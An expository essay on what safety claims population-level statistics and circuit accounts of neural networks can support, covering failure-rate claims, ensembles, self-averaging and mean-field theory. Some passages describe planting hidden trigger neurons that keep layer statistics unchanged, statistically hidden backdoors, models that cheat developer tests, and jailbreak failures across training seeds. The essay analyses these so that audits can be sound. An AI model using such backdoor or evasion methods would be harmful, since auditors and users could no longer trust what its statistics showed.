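# What safety claims population-level statistical descriptions of a neural network can support

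## Two ways to describe a network and four kinds of safety claim

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable coefficients, which a computer fits to examples. No engineer writes down the rule that a trained network follows, so evidence that it is safe has to come from tests or from a description of what goes on inside it. Researchers use two kinds of description. A population-level description gives averages, variances and other statistics of a large collection, such as all the neurons in a layer. A circuit-level account names particular components of one network and explains the algorithm they carry out together. Safety claims also differ in kind, and good evidence that a network hardly ever fails can be worthless as evidence that nobody can make it fail.

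### Neurons, weights and training

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its numerical inputs x₁, …, xₙ by a number called a weight, then adds the products and a constant called the bias. The sum, z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, is the neuron's preactivation. A fixed activation function then turns z into the neuron's output, called its activation. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, with weights 2 and −1 and no bias, the inputs 3 and 4 give a preactivation of 2 and an activation of 2, while the inputs 1 and 4 give a preactivation of −2 and an activation of 0.

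Neurons that take the same inputs form a layer, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The width n is the number of neurons in a layer, and the depth L is the number of layers. Even small networks have many coefficients. One drawn in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021), with four inputs, three layers of five neurons and a single output, has 91 weights and biases. Large networks at the time had over 100 billion. Language models use a more elaborate design, the transformer, which adds components called attention heads that carry information from one position in a text to another.

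Before training, random initialisation sets the weights to random values, usually drawn from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). Training then changes the weights in many small steps to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the network's output is, averaged over the training examples.

A failure rate is defined only for a particular input distribution D, which assigns a probability to each possible input. For a chatbot, D might be the distribution of prompts that users send in a month. The same network can have a low failure rate on one month's prompts and a high rate on the next month's. Theorists often choose a simpler D. For example, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses lists of independent numbers drawn from a bell curve.

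### One layer, described twice

Suppose a newly initialised layer has 10,000 ReLU neurons and no biases. Its input is 10,000 numbers whose mean square is 1. Its weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, the same rule that Wu and colleagues use.

Each preactivation is then a sum of 10,000 small independent terms. Variances of independent terms add, so the preactivation has mean 0 and variance (2/n)(x₁² + … + xₙ²) = 2. About half the neurons get a negative preactivation and output zero. Averaging the ReLU over the bell curve gives a mean activation of 1/√π, about 0.56, and a mean square of 1, hence a variance of 1 − 1/π, about 0.68. The average over the layer's actual 10,000 neurons will typically miss 0.56 by about √(0.68/10,000), or 0.008. And since the mean square has come back to 1, the same calculation works, to a good approximation, for the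 next layer. Two numbers summarise 10,000 activations, for almost every draw of the weights, and nobody had to look at a single weight to get them. (The randomness here lies in the weights, with the input held fixed; an average over inputs for one fixed network is a different quantity.)

Shuffling the neurons would leave both numbers unchanged, whereas a circuit-level account depends on which neuron does what. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. One test task was to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and they traced this ability to 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the earliest layer, one neuron (the "quote detector") is positive on an opening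 quotation mark of either kind, and another (the "quote type classifier") is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the quote detector to locate the opening mark and copies the classifier's value to the end of the text, where its sign determines which mark comes next. Freezing every node outside the circuit at its average activation preserved performance on the task, while removing the circuit's own nodes ruined it.

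Switching off one neuron with activation 3 in a layer of 10,000 lowers the layer's mean activation by 0.0003. If the network needs that neuron to close quotations correctly, a researcher who tracked only the mean and variance could hardly tell that it had lost the ability.

A circuit can also help identify inputs on which a model will fail. For a second task, closing nested lists, Gao and colleagues found an attention head that estimates the depth of nesting by averaging a "bracket detector" over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a longer list would dilute the average, and the model did fail to close the brackets properly on long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability, without the forced zeros, had the same weakness.

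### How far a network resembles a gas

Physics describes a gas at the same two levels. A litre of air has a pressure, a temperature and a volume, and it also has about 10²² molecules, each with its own position and speed. Physicists can work out the pressure without tracking individual molecules. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) uses this comparison, noting that physicists derive the ideal gas law for infinitely many particles and that it still describes real gases accurately. Similarly, theorists let the width of a network go to infinity and follow the whole population of neurons while ignoring what each one does. Simon and colleagues call the resulting science "learning mechanics" and hope that it will be the physics of deep learning, with mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for circuits, as its biology.

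The comparison is close to exact for the untrained layer above, because its neurons are interchangeable and their weights are independent, much like the molecules of a dilute gas. It fails after training, which selects the weights. Roberts and Yaida, who favour the physical approach, grant that the components of a trained network become "very finely-tuned" and that useful output depends on the particular tuning. Unlike any molecule of steam, a few neurons among thousands may be responsible for an entire skill, as in the quotation circuit.

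The comparison also fails for inputs. Even with only 100 independent molecules in a box, the chance that they all gather in the left half is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. Physicists can ignore this possibility because nobody can arrange the molecules that way. But a prompt with probability 10⁻³⁰ under D is a string of characters, and anyone who finds it can type it as often as they like.

A network is in one respect easier to study than a gas, because anyone with the model file can read every weight and record every activation. Working with averages is therefore optional, and it is justified only if it makes possible calculations that the full list of weights does not.

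### Four kinds of claim

ℓ(x) is the loss of a network on input x. When we only care whether the network fails, ℓ(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. E is the average and P is the probability when x comes from D.

An average claim has the form E[ℓ(x)] ≤ a. For example, an insurer might say that a certain car averages at most two collisions per million kilometres on a country's roads. A single crash, however severe, does not refute such a claim, but a large random sample does if its average exceeds a by more than chance could explain. If the claimed failure rate is at most 1%, the rate measured on 10,000 random inputs should be no more than a few tenths of a percentage point above 1%, and a measured rate of 2% would refute the claim.

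A typical-case claim has two thresholds, u and ρ. It takes the form P[ℓ(x) ≤ u] ≥ 1 − ρ, which means that at most a fraction ρ of inputs have a loss above u. An example is "At least 99 in 100 patients of this weight tolerate this dose." To refute it, a doctor needs a representative group in which clearly more than one patient in 100 reacts badly. The severity of the reactions doesn't matter, because the claim puts no limit on the exceptions. A typical-case claim can also describe a collection of networks. For example, the figure of 0.56 for the mean activation is a typical-case claim about random initialisations. Markov's inequality relates average and typical-case claims. If the loss is never negative and averages a, then at most a fraction a/u of inputs can have a loss of u or more. With an average loss of 0.01, at most 1% of inputs can have a loss of 1 or more.

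The formula for a rare-event claim is again a probability, P[failure] ≤ ε or P[failure] ≈ ε, but ε is too small to measure by ordinary testing. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines the problem this way for a yes-or-no property of a model's output and a formally specified input distribution. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ as a range where plain sampling is impractical. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that engineers can validate aircraft and cars to an extremely low chance of failure, and that machine learning has lacked such guarantees. A single failure in a million random inputs would all but refute a claimed rate of 10⁻⁹, since the chance of seeing one at that rate is at most 1 in 1,000. A million inputs without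 a failure would do little to confirm the claim, because a rate of 10⁻⁷ would very probably produce no failures either.

Such small numbers matter at scale. A chatbot that answers a billion prompts a day with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ fails once a day on average. Angell, Singhal and colleagues argue in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that the tail is worth measuring because even rare behaviours will occur at billions of queries a day.

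A worst-case claim has the form "ℓ(x) ≤ u for every x in a stated set S" and contains no probability. One counterexample refutes it, however it was found. Failing to find one proves little when S is large. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* illustrates this with an imaginary AI engineering assistant that must never suggest an action that would cause large-scale harm. Testers can search for project descriptions that trigger such a suggestion and retrain the system on each one they find, but there are too many descriptions to check them all, and users may later search with more resources than the testers had.

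In some fields a single test can support a worst-case claim. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of crash testing. A car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h should also protect them at every lower speed, because force equals mass times acceleration and a slower crash means a smaller force. The argument also assumes that a smaller force never does more harm, but engineers can examine that assumption. According to the paper, there is no such theory for neural networks. It describes a talking toy that passes a benchmark of safe and dangerous requests, where every dangerous request happens to contain the word "help". The toy may have learned to refuse only requests containing that word, in which case it will answer a request for bomb-making instructions that leaves it out.

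Published measures often combine two of these forms. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual measure of adversarial robustness for image classifiers, which takes the highest loss that any permitted small change to each image can cause, then averages over images. This measure puts a worst-case claim about changes ("for every change") inside an average over D. The paper proposes replacing "every change" with "all but a fraction ρ of changes". Even ρ = 0 is weaker than "every change", because in a continuous space a single bad change can exist and still have probability zero.

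### Equal averages, opposite worst cases

Suppose a million prompts are equally likely, and two chatbots, A and B, choose their words partly at random, as language models normally do. A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a harmful answer to each prompt. B always gives a harmful answer to 1,000 particular prompts and never to the other 999,000.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
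| Share of prompts with no risk at all | 0% | 99.9% |
| Failure rate on the worst prompt | 0.1% | 100% |
| Average rate if B's bad prompts become ten times as common | 0.1% | 1% |

A test on 10,000 random prompts should turn up about ten failures in either chatbot, and no amount of such testing will distinguish them. Sending each failed prompt a second time will, because B fails again and A almost never does. B is the better system on the typical-case claim "no risk on at least 99.9% of prompts", while A is better on the worst-case claim "no prompt fails more than 1% of the time". An opponent who knows one of B's bad prompts needs only one attempt. Against A, no prompt works better than any other, but 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer.

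The last row of the table is an example of distribution shift, a change between testing and use in how often different inputs occur. Wu and Hilton care about rare outputs because such a shift can make bad inputs much more common than they were in testing.

### Predictions, estimates and bounds

Any of the four claims can rest on a prediction, an estimate with known error, or a proved bound, and writers on AI safety do not always distinguish these.

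A prediction is a consequence that someone draws from a theory and then checks, and the size of its error is unknown until the check. Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to be a science that makes and checks such predictions. They describe the research it grows out of as favouring "accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds".

An estimate with known error specifies how far off it is likely to be, and over which collection of inputs or networks. In the simplest case, sampling N random inputs, the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Wu and colleagues compute a network's average output from its weights, without running the network on any input, and prove how fast the squared error falls as the width grows. Their theorem averages this error over random draws of the weights, so one unusual network could have a far larger error, and a trained network's weights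 are not a random draw.

A proved bound is an inequality that must hold if its premises do. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proves several lower bounds on the accuracy of one-layer transformers that pick out the largest number in a short list. The proofs use an understanding of the models' mechanism, so they need less computation than proofs that don't. These bounds count against the view of Stanovsky and colleagues that deep learning precludes guarantees, although the models are tiny.

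Whether a claim is proved is a separate question from whether it covers the worst case. Accuracy is an average, so a proof from a circuit can be a proof of an average claim. Gao and colleagues foresaw the failure on long lists, which is a claim about particular bad inputs, but they did not prove it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which sets out a framework for high-assurance systems, accepts proof certificates, probabilistic bounds and asymptotic guarantees, always relative to a formal statement of the desired property and a model of the surroundings. An asymptotic guarantee holds as the width goes to infinity, so it may give no numerical bound for a network of width 10,000.

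### The question and two simple answers

Which of the four claims can a population-level description support, and which can a circuit-level account support? In each case, is that support a prediction, an estimate or a bound?

Statistical descriptions seem able to support claims about more than averages, since Wu and colleagues report that their statistical method gains most over sampling when the event in question is rare. But simple statistics can miss important differences. The mean and variance of a layer barely change when a network loses a whole skill, and chatbots A and B have the same average failure rate. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) goes further than Wu and colleagues. It proposes using renormalisation, a procedure from physics that removes fine detail step by step while tracking its influence on what remains,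 to bound how much the discarded detail of a network can matter. The paper is a research agenda, and its stated goals are guarantees "or at least diagnostics".

The best evidence that circuits give guarantees is the set of bounds in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, but these cover only a toy task and transformers without the ordinary neuron layers that larger models have. Gao and colleagues established the quotation circuit by experiment on a chosen set of prompts, without a proof, and some of the nodes they examined had other meanings in Python code more broadly. A circuit never explains a network completely, and a worst-case proof has to assume that all the small unexplained remainders add up in the most harmful direction. *Compact Proofs* identifies this accumulation as a key obstacle and suggests settling for heuristic guarantees about the typical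 case.

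## Which population the statistics are about

Theorists of neural networks compute statistics over four kinds of collection, or ensemble: random settings of the weights, random inputs to one network, the neurons within a layer, and repeated training runs. A company deploys one model with one set of weights, and how much we can learn about that model from a statistic depends on which ensemble it was computed over.

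### Four ensembles

Let f_θ(x) be the output of a network with weights θ on an input x. An average over random weights holds x fixed and redraws θ. It describes what to expect from an untrained network, but by itself it implies nothing about a particular trained one.

Averaging over random inputs means holding θ fixed and drawing x from the input distribution D. The result describes the deployed model itself, but it depends on D, and users may send inputs from a different distribution.

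Averaging over the neurons in a layer keeps the weights and the input fixed, so the result describes how the deployed model responds to that input. It involves no probability, and anyone with the model file can compute it by running the network once. But the next layer gives each neuron its own weight, so the average may not determine the output.

A developer can also repeat training with the same data and settings but a different seed, the number that determines random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Statistics over such runs describe the training recipe. If one run in 100 produces a model that leaks passwords, 1% is a reasonable degree of belief that the deployed model leaks them only for someone who has not yet examined it, because that model either leaks them or doesn't.

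Wu and colleagues use the physics terms "quenched" for an average over inputs for one fixed network and "annealed" for an average over the choice of weights. They point out that theories of wide random networks deal almost exclusively with annealed averages. Their method estimates a quenched average, and they average over weights only to measure its accuracy.

Physicists use "quenched" and "annealed" more strictly. Their standard case is a spin glass, a magnet whose N atoms interact with random strengths J that stay fixed. For each J, the partition function Z(J) is the sum of e^(−βE) over all arrangements of the atoms, where E is the energy of an arrangement and β is the inverse temperature. The free energy per atom is −log Z(J)/(βN). Physicists get the quenched free energy by averaging log Z(J) over J, and the annealed one by averaging Z(J) first and then taking the logarithm, which is much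 easier. Both are therefore averages over the disorder J, which corresponds to a network's weights.

The order of averaging and taking the logarithm can matter a great deal. *Statistical physics of inference* (Zdeborová and Krzakala, 2015) gives an example in which Z is e^(−βN) in one sample out of N and e^(−2βN) in all the others. Almost every large sample has a free energy of 2 per atom, and so does the quenched average. The annealed result is 1, because Z is so large in the rare samples that they dominate the average. With N = 100 and β = 1, Z is about 10⁴³ times larger in the one unusual sample than in each of the others. The annealed average suits materials whose disorder changes as fast as the atoms move, whereas a deployed network's weights stay fixed while its inputs change.

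### When one network can stand for the rest

Some quantities take nearly the same value in almost every member of a large ensemble. Physicists call them self-averaging. If A_n(θ) is a quantity measured in a network of width n with random weights θ, it is self-averaging when, for every ε > 0,

P( |A_n(θ) − E[A_n]| > ε ) → 0 as n → ∞.

Martin (2026), in *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning*, uses the relative variance V = Var(A_n)/(E[A_n])² as a test. By Chebyshev's inequality, A_n differs from its mean by more than a relative error of ε in at most a fraction V/ε² of networks. For any fixed ε, that fraction tends to zero if V does.

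Whether this happens depends on the quantity, even within one small network. Take a single hidden layer and one output,

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ a_i φ(w_i·x),

where φ is the ReLU, w_i is the list of weights into neuron i, and a_i is that neuron's output weight. Suppose that x and the w_i follow the same rules as in the 10,000-input layer described earlier, so that each preactivation w_i·x has mean 0 and variance 2, and that the a_i are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

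The layer's mean squared activation is q = (1/n) Σ φ(w_i·x)², and its expected value is 1. The fourth power of an activation averages ½ · 3 · 2² = 6, so each squared activation has variance 6 − 1 = 5, and q has variance 5/n. Its standard deviation falls from 0.22 at width 100 to 0.022 at width 10,000, so q is self-averaging. In deeper networks the layers depend on one another. For these networks, *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) assumes self-averaging without proof, meaning that preactivations across the neurons of one wide network follow the same distribution as those of a single neuron across many random networks. *On the effect of the activation function* (2019) proves that the layer's mean square converges, and the proof covers the activation functions in practical use.

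The output f(x), by contrast, varies from network to network no matter how wide they are. With the hidden activations held fixed, f(x) is a sum of independent terms a_i φ(w_i·x)/√n, whose variances add up to q. Since q is close to 1, f(x) follows a bell curve across networks with mean 0 and variance close to 1. The theory correctly predicts this distribution but cannot predict the sign of f(x) for any one network, because reversing the sign of every a_i produces an equally probable network with the same hidden layer and the opposite output on every input. If a positive output meant "refuse this request", half of all networks would refuse. An auditor could find out whether the deployed network was one of them by running it once on x, but not from any statistic of the hidden layer.

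The same network shows why Wu and colleagues insist on distinguishing the average over inputs from the average over networks. Let the entries of x now be random draws from a bell curve with variance 1, and keep the weights fixed. Each neuron's activation averages about 0.56 over inputs, so the network's average output is close to 0.56 · S, where S = (1/√n) Σ a_i. This is about 0.56 for a network with S = 1 and about −0.56 for one with S = −1. The average over networks is 0, which is wrong for nearly all of them. Anyone who reads the a_i can compute S, and Wu and colleagues' method, cumulant propagation, extends this kind of calculation to deeper networks.

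### A neuron built from averages

Averaging the parts of many systems can also produce a system unlike any of them. *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model* (Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues, 2002) showed this for a simulated crab nerve cell. Five conductances in the model set how strongly different ion currents can flow. Of 2,000 cells with random sets of conductances, 164 fired exactly one spike per burst. A cell built with the average conductances of those 164 fired three spikes per burst.

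Nearly all the one-spike cells had a low sodium conductance, a low value of one potassium conductance, or both, since a second spike requires plenty of each. On a chart of these two conductances the cells form an L, so the mean lies in the empty space between its arms. Adding the spread to the description doesn't help much. Golowasch and colleagues sampled 500 more cells from within one standard deviation of the mean, allowing for correlations, and only 28% fired a single spike. Nor could one have predicted this failure from the histogram of either conductance alone. Averaging did work for cells with two or more spikes per burst. Marder, a co-author of the study, looks back on it in *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* (2023) and grants that means often reflect the individuals behind them.

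Artificial networks can fail in the same way. The two-neuron network φ(x) + φ(−x), with input weights 1 and −1, computes the absolute value of x. Swapping the neurons gives weights −1 and 1 and the same function. Averaging the two weight lists gives 0 and 0, and a network with those weights outputs zero for every input. This is a reason not to treat the average weights as a typical network, or to assume that a mean and a variance mark out the region where the good networks lie. The objection doesn't apply to q, which is an average of what the neurons do.

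### From the ensemble to the deployed network

A safety argument from an ensemble has two premises and a conclusion:

1. All but a fraction δ of the networks in the ensemble have some property.
2. The deployed network belongs to the ensemble.
3. So the deployed network has the property.

The conclusion does not yet follow, because the deployed network could be one of the exceptions. Membership in the population also shows too little, because a Gaussian distribution gives every list of weights nonzero probability density, including the weights of a sabotaged model. "Belongs to" must mean that the network was drawn at random from the population, by a process unrelated to the property. The argument then fails with probability at most δ.

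Training selects weights for what they make the network do, so a trained network is not a random draw from the initialisation distribution. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, tried to measure how strong this selection is. They started from a trained network's weights and moved in random directions until its predictions changed by more than a small threshold. They then used the distances to estimate how much of the initialisation distribution lies in that neighbourhood. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimated the chance of drawing a network from the neighbourhood at initialisation to be about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

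A tiny probability is not enough to make something atypical, since any particular deal of a pack of cards is also improbable. The shrinking of the neighbourhood during training is better evidence, because it means that networks that behave like the trained one are far rarer than networks that behave like the untrained one. The method tends to underestimate volumes, and Scherlis and Belrose do not know how accurate their estimates are. Still, a theorem that allows for exceptions in one network out of 10^1000 could fail for every network that behaves like Pythia 31M.

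Martin argues that training can undo self-averaging. The argument concerns the eigenvalues of a layer's weight-correlation matrix, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies different directions in its input. In many trained layers the large eigenvalues follow a power law, with density proportional to λ^(−α), whereas those of a layer with independent Gaussian weights do not. If such a law held without an upper cutoff, the mean would be infinite for α ≤ 2, and a few eigenvalues would dominate any sample average. Martin interprets α = 2 as the boundary between good learning and overfitting, based on fits to existing models and heuristic arguments from physics. More modest evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who used their estimator to train a small network to imitate another. This did slightly worse than ordinary training, and they suggest this may be because the estimator's guarantees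 cover random weights and not partly trained ones.

One way to avoid the premise is to replace "drawn at random" with a condition that an auditor can check on a single network. *A Concentration Result for Multilayer Feedforward Neural Networks* (Koponen, 2026) proves that if the weights into every neuron of a layer follow nearly the same smooth distribution, the output is close to one fixed value for almost all inputs made of independent random numbers. An auditor only has to sort the weights to check this condition. But the theorem also requires nonnegative weights and neurons that take something like an average or a maximum. A network that meets all its conditions hardly reacts to differences between such inputs, so useful networks are likely to fail the check.

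Deliberate tampering undermines the premise even more, because the attacker can choose which statistics to preserve. In the worked example at width 10,000, suppose an attacker picks a random direction u of length 1 in the input space and replaces 100 hidden neurons with copies of φ(√2 u·x − 12), each with output weight 1. On an ordinary random input, √2 u·x exceeds 12 with probability below 10⁻¹⁶, so the copies stay inactive. Losing 100 working neurons lowers q by about 0.01, less than half its normal spread from network to network. But adding 15u to an input, a change of 15% of the input's length, raises the output by about 9, when it would normally lie between −3 and 3.

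This attack is crude, since comparing the neurons would expose the copies. Zdeborová and Krzakala describe a subtler possibility called quiet planting. Someone colours the points of a graph, then draws random links only between points of different colours. If the links are few enough, the graph has the same typical properties as one linked entirely at random, but its maker knows a valid colouring. Cryptographers have designed backdoors for neural networks that also hide structure from statistical tests.

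Less careful tampering can affect the measurement. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier to do well on its training images and badly on another set. On the training images, it was indistinguishable from a normal classifier. Its neighbourhood was smaller than the normal classifier's by the end of training, though it had been larger earlier. Nobody had designed this classifier to evade the measurement.

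### The ensemble of trained networks

A defender of the statistical approach can replace the population of random weights with a population of trained networks, so that each draw includes training. Some quantities are stable across that population. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) trained 20 copies of a network from different starting weights and found that their outputs varied less around their average as the width grew. It had subtracted each network's untrained output, which removes the random term that never shrinks in the worked example. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained language models with 300 million parameters from five seeds, and the final losses had a standard deviation of only about 0.008.

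More specific behaviour varies more between random seeds. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy differed greatly across eight seeds for 1.3-billion-parameter models, while perplexity, a measure based on the average loss, stayed relatively stable. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models from different runs and found that they agreed less on rare words than on common ones. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the same further training of the same model gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

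Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, took models from three pretraining runs on each of 25 data mixtures, gave them all the same safety training, and recorded how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 adversarial prompts. When two copies of one pretraining run differed only in the seed of the safety training, their failure rates per prompt had a correlation of 0.984. For two pretraining runs on the same data, the correlation was 0.811. Repeating a pretraining run from its own seed gave a correlation little higher than that, because small differences in hardware and software were enough to produce a different model. The overall failure rate depended more on the data, which accounted for roughly half of its variation between models, though with wide uncertainty. Statistics over training runs can therefore help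 predict how often the deployed model will fail, but they are a poor guide to which prompts will make it fail.

Even for the overall rate, the argument works only if the deployed model is chosen at random from the ensemble. Suppose each run has a 1% chance of producing a model that cheats on the developer's tests, and that cheating raises the score. If the developer trains 20 models and releases the one with the highest score, the chance of releasing a model that cheats can be as high as 18%. Later fine-tuning or tampering also takes the model out of the ensemble, unless the ensemble includes those steps.

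The developer must also know the statistics of the ensemble, and measuring them takes many training runs. If 20 runs all turn out well, the true share of bad runs could still be 14%, because at that rate 20 good runs in a row would happen about one time in 20. Few developers can afford to train their largest model 20 times. The alternative is to compute the distribution of trained networks from theory, but mean-field equations make this possible only for some idealised kinds of training.

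Wu and colleagues expect that estimates for a trained network will need more than its final weights. They think a method will probably also need a record of how the network was trained or, if an adversary chose the network, how the adversary chose it. They suggest that a method could use this record to split the weights into a part that training selected and a remainder that still behaves as if it were random.

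## What mean-field and effective theories say about typical behaviour

Mean-field theory treats each neuron as responding to the average effect of all the others, so a few averages per layer can replace thousands of activations. Theorists first worked it out for random weights and later extended it to training. It predicts some quantities well, including how deep a network can be before training fails. But these quantities are averages or describe a typical network, so a rare behaviour barely affects them.

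### How a signal passes through random layers

Suppose that every layer has n neurons, with independent random weights of mean 0 and variance σ_w²/n, and random biases of variance σ_b². Neuron i in layer ℓ+1 has the preactivation z_i = Σ W_ij φ(z_j) + b_i, where the z_j are the preactivations in layer ℓ and φ is the activation function. With layer ℓ held fixed, the variances of the independent terms add, so z_i has variance

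σ_w² · (1/n) Σ φ(z_j)² + σ_b².

This is exact. The mean-field step replaces the average over n neurons with its expected value, which works in a wide layer because the average is self-averaging. If the preactivations in layer ℓ follow a bell curve with variance v_ℓ, and g is a random number from the standard bell curve, then

v_{ℓ+1} = σ_w² E[φ(√v_ℓ · g)²] + σ_b².

Applying this rule repeatedly gives the variance at any depth. With many activation functions it settles at a steady value v*.

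Now feed the network two inputs that differ slightly. If neuron j's preactivations differ by a small δ_j, its activations differ by about φ′(z_j)δ_j, where φ′ is the slope of φ. The same argument then shows that each layer multiplies the mean squared difference by

χ = σ_w² E[φ′(√v* · g)²].

If χ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, where small differences die out and the network can no longer tell similar inputs apart. If χ is above 1, it is in the chaotic phase, where small differences grow until similar inputs look unrelated. The boundary χ = 1 is called the "edge of chaos".

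For ReLU without biases, half the neurons output zero, so E[φ²] = v/2. The slope is 0 for those neurons and 1 for the rest, so E[φ′²] = 1/2. The earlier examples use a weight variance of 2/n, so σ_w² = 2, v_{ℓ+1} = v_ℓ and χ = 1. The variance and the size of a small difference therefore stay the same at every depth.

χ describes only small differences. Two unrelated inputs, with correlation 0, have a correlation of about 0.32 after one ReLU layer and 0.87 after ten. A deep ReLU network therefore gradually makes all inputs look alike, even at χ = 1.

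### Which depths can train

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) derived the initial weight variance 2/n for image classifiers. An older rule used 1/n, which is right for neurons without the ReLU's cut-off but halves the signal's variance at every ReLU layer, leaving about a billionth of it after 30 layers. In the paper's experiments, a 22-layer network learned under either rule, while a 30-layer network learned with 2/n and stalled completely with 1/n. The variance calculation predicted whether a network would learn but not how well, since the 30-layer network that learned had an error rate of 38.6%, compared with 33.8% for a 14-layer one.

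Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, used χ to derive a limit on how deep a trainable network can be. In the ordered phase, differences between inputs shrink like e^(−ℓ/ξ), where ξ = −1/ln χ. The gradients, which training uses to adjust each weight, shrink at a rate set by the same χ as they pass back through the layers. Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), using the S-shaped tanh activation function. Training succeeded when depth was below about 6ξ, which is about 57 layers for χ = 0.9 and about 300 for χ = 0.98.

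The number 6 came from the experiments, not the theory, but the same limit held for both datasets and across different training methods and durations. The theory also correctly predicted that dropout, a technique that randomly switches off neurons during training, removes the edge of chaos. Dropping just 1% of neurons limited trainable depth to about 100 layers.

### Infinite width

As the width goes to infinity at fixed depth, the outputs of a random network on any list of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution. A random function with this property is called a Gaussian process. We need only the covariance of the outputs on each pair of inputs to specify it, and we can compute that covariance with a two-input version of the variance rule. The covariance measures how similar the outputs on two prompts are likely to be.

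A second limit describes training. For small changes in the weights, the output is close to a straight-line approximation,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

where θ₀ is the list of initial weights and ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each weight. A training step on an example x′ then changes the output on x in proportion to the neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀). With the usual scaling of the weights, K stays fixed during training at infinite width, so training to minimise squared error becomes a form of linear regression with an exact solution. According to Simon and colleagues, theorists can predict the test error of such networks accurately.

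These networks, however, don't learn features, meaning that the hidden neurons respond to inputs in the same way after training as before. The one-layer network f(x) = (1/√n) Σ a_i φ(w_i·x) shows why. Training can change the output by about 1 by moving each of the n preactivations by only about 1/√n, since each neuron then contributes about 1/n to the change. With 10,000 neurons, that is a shift of about 0.01 in preactivations whose normal size is 1.4, so inspecting the neurons would not reveal a newly learned feature such as a quote detector. Simon and colleagues add that the theory often overestimates how many examples real networks need.

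### Corrections for finite width

Real layers have finitely many neurons, so their averages fluctuate. In a ReLU network with weight variance 2/n, each layer multiplies the mean square of the signal by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/n. Let V be the product of these factors after ℓ layers. Then E[V] = 1 and E[V²] = (1 + 5/n)^ℓ. Across random networks, a preactivation in that layer follows a bell curve whose variance is itself random, which gives it heavier tails than an ordinary bell curve. The usual measure of the excess is the fourth cumulant, which is zero for a bell curve. Here, with the input scaled to give the first preactivations variance 1, it is

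κ₄ = 3[(1 + 5/n)^ℓ − 1].

*Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks* (Nica and Ortmann, 2026) uses this formula to correct the bell curve. At width 100, κ₄ is 0.31 after two layers and 1.43 after eight. When the ratio of depth to width, ℓ/n, is small, κ₄ is close to 15ℓ/n, so the accuracy of the infinite-width theory depends on this ratio and not on width alone.

Roberts and Yaida reach the same conclusion for trained networks. They write the distribution of the trained function as the infinite-width result plus corrections proportional to 1/n, 1/n², and so on. The first correction is enough to restore feature learning and the effect of the training method. Its size relative to the infinite-width result is about L/n, which is 0.01 for a network of 100 layers with 10,000 neurons each. When L/n is well above 1, they expect networks to differ so much from one another that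 no effective theory works.

A correction that barely changes predictions of typical behaviour can greatly change the estimated probability of a rare event. Nica and Ortmann prove that, at fixed depth, the bell curve's absolute error in the probability of any event is at most a multiple of 1/n, and that including κ₄ reduces this bound to a multiple of 1/n². For a network of width 1,000 with eight layers, the bell curve gives a chance of about 3 in 10 million that a preactivation lies more than five standard deviations above zero. Including κ₄ raises this to about 11 in 10 million, and later terms raise it further. The change from including κ₄ is less than one in a million, but the original estimate was too low by a factor of about four or more.

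At finite width, the typical network also differs from the average. In the ReLU network the average of V stays at 1, but most networks have a smaller V, because a product of fluctuating factors is usually below its mean. The typical value falls by a factor of about e^(−2.5/n) per layer. After 100 layers, a typical network of width 100 keeps about 8% of its mean square, while one of width 10,000 keeps 97.5%.

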